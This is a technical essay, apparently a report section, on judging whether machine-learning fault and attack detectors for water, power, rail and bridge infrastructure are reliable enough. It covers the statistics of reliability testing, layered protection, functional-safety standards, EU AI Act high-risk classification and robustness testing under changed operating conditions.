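| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | about 34,000 years | 34 years |

These are the most favourable figures because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Even a system whose true failure rate just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the 3-million-hour test. To have a 90% chance of completing it without a failure, a system needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

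Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior view, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who concluded from the same 1,000 hours that the system would probably last a million would essentially have to have believed that before the test.

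A target for failures per demand requires less testing. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of faults requires testing it on about 300 faults and missing none. The public benchmarks are much smaller. One detector discussed earlier caught every attack in WADI, but with only 14 attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is 19%. Catching all 35 attacks in SWaT would lower the bound to about 8%.

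Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception that fits many monitoring models. Even very high reliability becomes testable if a system rarely receives an input that matters and testers can run such inputs much faster than they occur in service. In their example, a system with one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one with ten inputs a second needs more than a million years. A developer could replay 300 pump faults in an afternoon, but collecting that many from a single pump with two or three faults a year would take over a century. Pooling the records of 120 pumps would provide 300 faults in about a year, if the pumps really are similar.

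### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, and monitoring data often don't meet this condition. Monitoring 1,000 stations for 3,000 hours each gives 3 million hours of data. But if all the stations run the same model and one autumn storm makes it fail at every station, the storm is closer to one independent trial than to 1,000.

The rule also requires conditions to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A bound from summer data therefore doesn't cover winter, even if the model's operational design domain (the stated conditions it is meant to work in) includes winter.

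Developers usually retrain a model after it fails, and the failure-free hours already recorded then apply only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. Even if every fix works, reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. In one command and control system, reaching a given mean time between failures took 22 times that length of testing early on, and 70 times that length after 130 failures. A model that engineers retrain every quarter may never accumulate enough failure-free hours to support a SIL 2 claim.

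Missed faults also raise no alarm, so unless someone finds them by inspection, the log will wrongly appear failure-free. Hours without a fault provide no evidence about detection. With one fault a year on average, even a disconnected detector has a 37% chance of getting through a year without missing anything. The hourly bound is still valid for the plant as a whole in that case, but it reflects how rarely faults occur, not how well the detector works.

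### Several layers of protection

Engineers usually set a separate safety target for each component, which can be much looser than the target for the whole system. To derive these targets, they start with the accident they want to prevent and work back to the component failures that would have to combine to cause it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) does this with diagrams called fault trees.

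Suppose the dosing equipment at a water plant develops a fault once a year that would put too much chlorine into the supply. A monitoring model stops the dosing pump when it recognises the fault, but misses 5% of such faults. A conventional trip, which cuts the pump's power when the measured chlorine passes a fixed limit, fails 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss the same fault with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so an overdose gets through once in 2,000 years on average. That is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, numerically within the SIL 3 range.

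Testing the two separately is also far more practical. Supporting the model's 5% miss rate takes about 60 faults without a miss, and supporting the trip's 1% takes about 300. Testing the pair as a single unit against the combined figure would take about 6,000.

All of this depends on the two layers failing independently. Suppose both read the same chlorine sensor, and half of the trip's failures happen because the sensor is dirty and reads low. The model then receives the same normal-looking reading, so both layers fail together in 0.5% of faults.

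| Protection | An overdose gets through once in | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trip alone | 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Trip and model, independent | 2,000 years | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Trip and model, sharing a sensor | 191 years | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, if the model never fails for any other reason | 200 years | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The shared sensor cuts the model's benefit from a factor of 20 to about two. Improving the model hardly helps, because the dirty sensor causes nearly all the remaining risk, and adding a second sensor would reduce that risk much more.

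Shared causes of failure are hard to rule out by testing, because they can be rare and still account for most of the risk. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

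Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. This problem may well be worse for two neural networks trained on the same data. A mechanical relief valve that contains no software and shares no sensor with the model is a much better backup than a second model.

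Some layers move the equipment to a safe state when anything looks wrong. This suits a train, which can stop, better than a power grid or a water supply, where cutting off the service can itself endanger people. False alarms in those systems are therefore a second hazard and need their own tolerable rate.

Because the design is layered, the model may not need to reach SIL 3, which answers much of the objection that it can't. The additional evidence that matters most at this point is evidence of what the model shares with the other protection. The plant's engineers need to know this, and they can't learn it from a score for the model alone, however well designed.

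### What the standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, marks AI as "not recommended" at every level except SIL 1, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). The paper presents this as a real loss and gives railway switch heating as an example of a SIL 3 system where AI could save energy. Sweden spends 10 to 15 million euros a year heating 6,800 switches and crossings.

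Nobody can confirm that conventional software meets the target either, but engineers can inspect it against its specification, which they can't do with a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Certification of conventional software therefore relies heavily on how people built it, including written specifications, reviews and tests tied to each requirement. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this makes up for what testing can't show. If a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next project will succeed is only 11 in 12.

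The standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this difference in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) and adopted unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards. A simple linear model with parameters set by engineers can qualify.
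- **Class II:** existing standards cover it only partly, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Deep learning models mostly belong in Class II or III. The report also grades how a system uses AI. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system, where it makes automated decisions or does something more limited, such as diagnostics. At level B, engineers use the AI only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

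A model that only warns maintenance staff would probably count as level C, as long as the plant would be acceptably safe without it. That stops being true if the utility cuts back its inspections because it has the model.

TR 5469 says that better accuracy suggests better quality, but that "it is not generally enough for ensuring required functional safety properties". It recommends calculating the size of a test from the target failure rate and the desired confidence, which is the calculation behind the rule of three. It also recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone. The options it lists are conventional back-up functions, supervisors that keep outputs within safe limits, and redundant models that differ in training data, sensors or hardware.

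TR 5469 is guidance and has no binding requirements. Those are due in its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second part is guidance and the third gives examples. The specification appears to be unpublished as of early December 2026. The latest recorded step for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

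The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 depends on this specification. Under the draft scope on BSI's consultation page for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Part 1 covers Class I software directly but Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November, according to IEC's entry for the new edition (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until both documents are published, developers have no finished cross-industry standard for certifying a neural network inside a SIL 2 function.

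## What the trustworthy-AI lists require

The functional safety standards deal mainly with how often a safety function may fail. Public bodies have also written broader lists of what makes an AI system trustworthy, and proposals to test monitoring models for more than accuracy usually draw on these lists.

In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. Both lists are voluntary. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still under way in 2026.

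The third list is law. Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market.

### The lists side by side

| Subject | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | EU AI Act | Mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Art. 15, accuracy | Model |
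| Coping with changed conditions | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | Art. 15, robustness | Model and system |
| Resisting attack | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Art. 15, cybersecurity | System |
| Preventing harm | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Art. 9, risk management | System |
| Information and explanation | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Art. 11, technical documentation; Art. 13, information for users | Model and organisation |
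| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Not one of the seven | Art. 14, human oversight | System and organisation |
| Data and privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Art. 10, data governance | Organisation |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Art. 10, checks for bias | Model and its data |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Art. 12, record-keeping | Organisation |
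| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Not one of the seven | Not in Art. 9 to 15 | Organisation |

The trustworthy-AI lists overlap heavily. *On the Establishment of Trust*, a 2026 conference paper by Lipps and Sinthungu on AI in critical infrastructure, counts robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight among the requirements shared by the European and American frameworks, although NIST covers human oversight outside its list of trustworthiness characteristics. NIST also describes validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. Both Kshirsagar and Cunha et al. take a similar position, treating good performance as necessary but not sufficient.

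None of the lists has a separate heading for calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The expert group comes closest, stating in its guidelines that when a system can't avoid occasional errors, it should be able to indicate how likely they are.

The last column of the table matters to a buyer because a supplier's certificate can't settle the items that belong to the organisation. A developer can measure a fault detector's recall on recorded data without visiting the plant. But the plant's network determines whether an intruder can feed the detector false readings, and its night staffing determines whether anyone can overrule the detector at night. The same detector with the same test results could therefore satisfy a list at one water company and fail it at another.

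### One word, several meanings

"Robustness" means something different in each list. The expert group's "technical robustness and safety" covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. NIST's framework defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, and places attacks under "secure and resilient". Article 15 of the AI Act connects robustness with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and puts deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity.

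A supplier that has tested its leak detector with noisy and missing readings, but never with falsified ones, can truthfully call it robust in the NIST or AI Act sense. A utility that asks only whether the detector is robust might reasonably think a yes also covers attacks, so it would do better to ask which disturbances the supplier tested.

The lists also differ on what "transparency" means. The expert group includes explaining individual decisions in it. NIST uses "transparency" for what information people can get about a system and "explainability" for how the system arrived at its output. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. Good instructions for use can provide much of that, and the Article requires information on the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a detector could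 probably comply without giving a reason for each alarm.

A legal "safety component" also differs from a safety function under IEC 61508, which has to act on the equipment. A model that only warns of a dangerous crack does not act on the equipment, and under ISO/IEC TR 5469 it might well stay outside the safety function, but EU law can still treat it as a safety component.

### When a monitoring model is high-risk

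The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III, point 2) includes AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure.

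The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, reworded the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

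The provider defines the system's intended purpose in its sales materials as well as its technical file, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act. A company that advertises its pump monitor as preventing chlorine accidents will find it hard to argue later that the product only saves on maintenance.

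The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as a safety component only if it performs at least one of six protective functions. Two of these involve monitoring: detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and detecting a need for maintenance where neglect may directly lead to such harm. The operator's government must also have designated it as critical under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

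McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system is outside the category if an undesignated operator uses it. Designated operators don't have to tell suppliers that they are designated, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk. The Commission suggests that operators require compliance in their purchasing documents.

The Commission also wants classifiers to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. But the draft doesn't specify how independent of the model the backup must be, and the value of layered protection depends largely on that independence.

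Systems used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. This could produce odd results for the detectors tested on the SWaT and WADI water testbeds. Researchers present many of them as attack detectors, which suggests a cybersecurity purpose, but they analyse tank levels and flows and might flag a failed valve as readily as an intruder. A supplier that sold such a detector to catch both attacks and equipment faults could not rely on the exclusion. The Commission's example of an excluded system monitors network traffic and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid.

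### Water, electricity, rail, bridges and dams

The draft guidelines and the European Commission's web page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, sort some common monitoring tasks into the two categories. The table applies to designated operators.

| Monitoring task | High-risk under point 2? |
|---|---|
| Water pressure monitoring | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
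| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |
| Predicting maintenance for a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |
| Recognising heavy objects on weak road bridges | Yes |
| Predicting maintenance of road infrastructure, as one precaution among several | No |
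| Railway monitoring | No, but other EU product law may apply |
| Dam monitoring | Not mentioned |

The Commission's draft is least clear about electricity. The Commission classifies one grid anomaly detector as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions, but excludes another because an operator checks its findings and it merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Nearly every grid anomaly detector both supports such decisions and enriches the decision-making process. The Commission also says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so the operator's check is a weak reason for excluding the second detector.

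The heating example has a similar problem. The Commission leaves out patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect faults but can't act on them. But detection is the first of the six protective functions, and the water pressure monitor isn't required to do more than detect.

Bridges are easier to classify. The test seems to be whether safety depends on the model, rather than whether traffic does. The Commission counts the heavy-object detector as high-risk even though the bridge can operate without it, and compares it to an emergency button. It excludes the maintenance tool partly because the system can function without it. On that reading, a crack detector that supplements regular inspections of a road bridge would not be high-risk, but one that replaced them probably would be. The Omnibus's wording about failure supports this, since a missed crack endangers people if nobody else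 is looking for it.

Point 2 covers road traffic but not railways, so the same crack detector could face different rules on neighbouring road and railway bridges. A railway AI system can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers AI safety components of products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, if those products need an outside conformity assessment. But the directive on railway interoperability is in Section B of that annex, and the AI Act's own requirements mostly don't apply directly to Section B products. Under the Omnibus, the sector's laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. A model that looks for cracked rails in photographs may also not count as a component of a regulated product.

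Whether a dam falls within the listed areas depends largely on its purpose. A reservoir dam that supplies a city could fall under water supply, and a hydroelectric dam could fall under electricity, which includes generation. A dam used only for flood control fits none of the listed areas, even though its collapse could kill more people than most of the failures the Commission describes.

All these examples come from draft guidelines. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission published the draft only in May. McCann FitzGerald gave 23 June as the end of the consultation, and DLA Piper (2026) later gave 23 July, so the Commission apparently extended it. A final version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. It will have to reflect the Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted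 after the draft came out, and courts will ultimately decide how to interpret the law.

### Dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including infrastructure monitors under point 2, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

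Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter for water services run directly by a city. The exemption covers a type of system, not only units already installed. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a pump monitor in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

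Developers often retrain monitoring models as plants change, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining alone counts as a change of design. A supplier could have a reason not to update an ageing model, because doing so might bring it under the Act.

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. The Act is written in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. When lawmakers adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, they still described the standards as delayed and warned that applying the requirements without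 them could greatly increase costs.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product law together. Such standards would help companies whose products fall under both, though they give the standards bodies more to write.

### Following robustness to a pass mark

Robustness, which is in all three lists, shows how much the lists help a developer judge whether a particular model is good enough.

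1. The principle comes from the expert group, which wants AI systems to behave reliably as intended and to minimise unintended harm. Few people would object, but nobody could test a pump monitor against that sentence.
2. Article 15 turns the principle into a legal duty. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness throughout its life and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The Article suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this.
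3. Article 9 requires a test before the system goes on the market. The provider must carry it out against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.
4. The provider then has to choose the disturbances, the metric and the threshold.

Suppose a provider tests its model by replaying 50 recorded faults from a pumping station. The model detects 45 under normal conditions (90% recall), 41 when one flow sensor is frozen (82%), and 30 when the station runs on its winter schedule (60%). The provider can now measure how much performance drops, but the expert group's requirements, NIST's framework and the AI Act don't set a threshold for deciding whether 82% is acceptable.

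A provider that had set its pass mark at 80% recall would pass the frozen-sensor test and fail the winter test, while a provider with an identical model and a pass mark of 55% would pass both. Even the frozen-sensor result is uncertain, because 41 catches out of 50 are consistent with a true recall of about 70% to 90%. A useful pass mark would have to specify the test size and confidence level as well as the percentage.

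The coming harmonised standards may cover how to choose metrics and report results, but they are unlikely to set a pass mark for robustness, since they have to apply to all kinds of high-risk AI, from exam grading to gas supply. IEC 61508 can set numerical limits on dangerous failures because engineers first work out what a failure at the particular plant would cause. A pass mark for robustness has to come from the same kind of analysis.

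The Act also lets providers of the systems in point 2 assess their own conformity through internal checks, without an outside certification body. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body.

### Fairness and privacy for a pump or a bridge

Fairness in these lists is mostly about people. The expert group and the lawmakers had in mind systems that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, where personal characteristics such as ethnic origin matter in a way they don't for a pump. The AI Act partly recognises this difference. For most Annex III systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before use, and people affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation. Point 2 systems are exempt from both rules.

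A monitoring model can work worse for some people than for others. For example, a city might have 100 water main faults a year, 80 in newer districts with many sensors and 20 in an older district with few. A model that catches 95% of the first group and 70% of the second has an overall recall of 90%, but it misses 30% of faults in the older district and 5% in the newer ones, a sixfold difference. If poorer households live in the older district, this is a fairness problem in the ordinary sense, and the overall recall figure does not show it.

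Article 10 covers this kind of case even if nobody calls it discrimination. It requires providers to look for biases in their data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, and training data dominated by new pipes could have that effect. Providers can check for this by reporting recall separately by district, pipe age and sensor density. An engineer concerned only with reliability would want the same breakdown, so a separate fairness test adds little here except the idea of comparing neighbourhoods. A fairness test matters more when a model ranks repairs, because a ranking based on customer complaints, for example, would favour areas where people complain more.

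Privacy concerns vary even more from one system to another. Vibration data from a bridge reveal almost nothing about anyone, but smart meter readings can reveal when a household is at home, and inspection drones and trackside cameras photograph passers-by and workers. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI in the electricity sector include camera systems that protect a site's perimeter by detecting people. For most sensor-based monitors, though, keeping plant data from potential attackers is a more serious concern than privacy, and it belongs under security.

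Every monitoring model should get a short check for fairness and privacy, and a few should get a long one. Giving fairness and privacy the same weight as missed faults in every assessment would take testing time away from the failures most likely to hurt people.

### NIST's plan for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun to adapt its general list to infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a two-page concept note from April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a "profile" that will help operators apply the framework and tell suppliers what the operators need. They list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation as stringent requirements in this sector. They also want more emphasis on resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life.

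Deterministic behaviour means the same input always produces the same output. A fault detector with fixed settings is normally deterministic, but an assistant built on a large language model may answer the same question differently each time. Determinism lets engineers replay an incident and reproduce the error, but it doesn't make errors rarer. A deterministic detector that misses a fault will miss it again whenever the same readings recur.

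A system that degrades gracefully loses its abilities gradually and reports what it has lost. If three of a water plant's 50 sensors fail, the model might keep monitoring the stages that the remaining sensors cover and flag the others to the operator. A fail-safe system leaves the plant in a safe condition even if the model fails completely, perhaps by falling back on conventional alarm limits.

Some of these ideas were already in the lists. NIST's 2023 framework mentions graceful degradation as part of resilience, and Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans. The note mainly adds determinism and a clearer sense of priority. One of its examples is a plant monitoring system that is hardened against hostile input and watched for changes that take it outside "verified regions of validity", which resemble an operational design domain. Engineers can test requirements like these directly by disconnecting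 a sensor or switching off the model and seeing what happens.

The note contains no thresholds, as one would expect of a concept note. In it, NIST asks for comments on use cases, gaps and confusing terms. NIST's announcement page, *Concept Note*, offers the note and a mailing list but no draft profile, and NIST doesn't seem to have released a draft so far.

### Are the lists too vague to fail?

Critics have complained about vagueness from the start. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the EU expert group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that its guidelines were "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He reported that the group had dropped its plan for "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Lipps and Sinthungu offer milder criticism, finding the European, OECD and NIST frameworks largely high-level and hard to put into practice, especially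 where two requirements conflict. For example, making a model easier to interpret may lower its performance, and making it more robust may make it harder to understand.

Keeping the requirements general is partly justified, because a single pass mark for every system would be wrong nearly everywhere. The miss rate that a railway can tolerate in an obstacle detector depends on how often its trains meet obstacles, so a law that fixed the rate would be pointless on some lines and dangerous on others. General requirements let people who know the infrastructure set the number. They also prompt developers to consider questions they might otherwise have skipped, such as what happens when a sensor freezes.

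A provider of a high-risk system will breach the AI Act if it keeps no technical documentation, builds in no event logging, or sets its test thresholds only after seeing the results, however good its model is. For a large company, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

But these are mostly failures of procedure, and on performance the criticism seems largely right. An authority that wanted to penalise the provider that chose a 55% threshold for its pump monitor would need evidence about that pumping station to show that 55% was not "appropriate". No authority has yet had to make such a case for an infrastructure monitor, since the duties don't apply until December 2027.

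Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so buyers will at least have a figure to compare with performance in service. But the Article doesn't prescribe a metric. Garg and colleagues got a point-adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI from random numbers, and a provider could declare the same score unless a standard or an authority rules it out.

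## Testing under changed conditions

A provider choosing disturbances for a robustness test would do well to start with ordinary ones. Seasons change, demand grows, and engineers reroute power or replace a pump. Any of these can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer built and tested a model on and the data the model meets in use. Held-out data from the same plant and the same months can't show how a model copes with such a shift, however carefully the developer avoids leakage. (Broken sensors and deliberate manipulation also change the data, but they need tests of their own.)

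### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a water utility trains two models on the same six months of data from one tank. One learns to predict the tank's level from the flows in and out. The other relies mostly on the time of day, because demand peaks at seven every morning. The two models predict the level equally well on held-out readings from those six months. When a public holiday moves the morning peak to ten, the first model stays accurate but the second raises false alarms.

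Researchers call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how easily this happens. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested the copies on photographs artificially degraded at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

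| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The drop in average accuracy was expected in 2020, but the spread between copies of the model was a new finding. Nearly all copies scored within a quarter of a point of the average on the standard test, but on pixelated images most would score between 15% and 25%. A copy's standard score also did not reliably predict its performance on degraded images. The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, so its size depends on the type of shift.

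The team found something similar with ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. That test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard one, but a statistical analysis suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain all of the extra variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known problem, in which a model learns a misleading clue because it improves the score on the training data. One skin cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on that data. In the underspecified case, a better model with the same score exists, but whether the developer gets it is a matter of luck. Developers can therefore use extra tests to find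 the better model without losing held-out accuracy.

They describe three kinds of test that could do this, all suited to a pump monitor. A developer can break the results down by group, such as old and new pumps. The developer can also test on data from different conditions, such as another season, or change one thing about a single recording, such as its time stamp, and check that the verdict stays the same. The last test would have exposed the second tank model at once.

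None of these experiments involved infrastructure, but the reasoning doesn't depend on photographs. A result under changed conditions applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model with the same design, so buyers can't rely on earlier results after a supplier retrains its product. The supplier should repeat the tests even if the new version has the same headline score.

### From operating conditions to a test grid

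Developers cannot test every possible change, so they need the operational design domain, which lists the ones that count. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take their railway definition from DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a 2025 specification that applies the idea from self-driving cars to trains. In their example, a model inspects photographs of welds, and experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30° either way) and how far the part may be out of position (5 mm).

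Limits like these are easy to turn into tests. A tester can measure recall with the part rotated by 0°, 15° and 30°, then at 35° to see whether recall drops gradually or suddenly outside the limit.

For power lines, *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) recommends varying the grid layout, the type and resistance of the fault, the load, and the amount of wind and solar power. Fault resistance is the resistance of whatever the current flows through at the fault, such as a tree branch. When it is high, little extra current flows, so the fault is harder to detect.

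Suppose a utility wants a fault detector for one rural line. It divides load and fault resistance into three ranges each and simulates 60 faults for each of the nine combinations. If the detector misses none, about 60 faults are needed to support a miss rate below 5%. The table shows how many faults the detector catches.

| Fault resistance | Light load | Normal load | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
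| 0–10 ohms | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10–50 ohms | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| 50–100 ohms | 57 | 55 | 33 |

Overall, the detector catches 503 of 540 faults, or 93%. At peak load and high resistance it catches only 55%, because the heavy normal current hides the small extra current from the fault. Setting a pass mark for each combination of load and resistance would reveal this weakness, which a 90% pass mark for the average would miss. If the utility weighted the combinations by how often they occur, and the worst one made up 1% of real faults, the average would rise to more than 97% and the weakness would be even harder to see.

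The utility could respond by excluding peak load from the operational design domain. It can measure the load, so it could switch to a conventional relay whenever the load gets too high. It can't exclude high-resistance faults this way, since nobody knows a fault's resistance before it happens. Limits on an operational design domain are useful only if someone can check them while the model is running.

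The number of test combinations also grows quickly. Adding four fault types and two switch positions turns the nine combinations into 72, and simulating 60 faults in each would take 4,320 runs. A well-chosen set of 12 combinations can include every pair of values at least once, such as each fault type at each load. But testing just those 12 could miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

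Engineers also have to update the domain as the plant changes. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that data drift large enough to require retraining also requires revising the domain, which is slow and expensive.

### How EvEMTBench varies the conditions

*EvEMTBench* systematically tests power-line protection under changed conditions. It uses simulated voltage and current recordings from four established test grids at 20 to 345 kilovolts (kV): a European medium-voltage grid, a 110 kV grid designed for protection studies, a model of New England's high-voltage network, and a simple grid with double lines.

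The benchmark has 24 tasks, built from 12 functions such as detecting a fault, naming its type and finding its position along the line. Some functions appear in several versions that give the model different amounts of information. In the local view, the model gets measurements from one end of the affected line; in the line view, from both ends; and in the global view, from across the grid. The local and line views make the job easier than it is for a real relay, because the benchmark has already selected the line with the fault.

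The data come in three sets:

| Data set | What varies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four grids, varied at random | Load and other operating conditions; faults | Training, validation and the ordinary test |
| The same grid, varied in fixed steps | Faults only, at one set of operating conditions | The shifted test |
| Many randomly generated grids | Layout, operating conditions and faults | Training models that will move to one of the four grids |

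The benchmark cuts each half-second recording into 50-millisecond windows that start 5 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their readings. A random split would put many nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, the benchmark keeps all windows from one simulation in the same set, whether training, validation or test. For the transfer tests, it also keeps all simulations of one layout together, and none of the four target grids appears among the training layouts. Developers may use only the training data to scale the signals or set the current threshold, and the software checks the sets for overlap before it calculates a score.

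The team tested a conventional threshold on the current, a random forest and four kinds of neural network. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, used summary figures such as each signal's average and peak. The team trained each learned model with five random seeds and reported results for whichever model did best on the validation data, without using the shifted data to choose it.

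### When the selected detector fails

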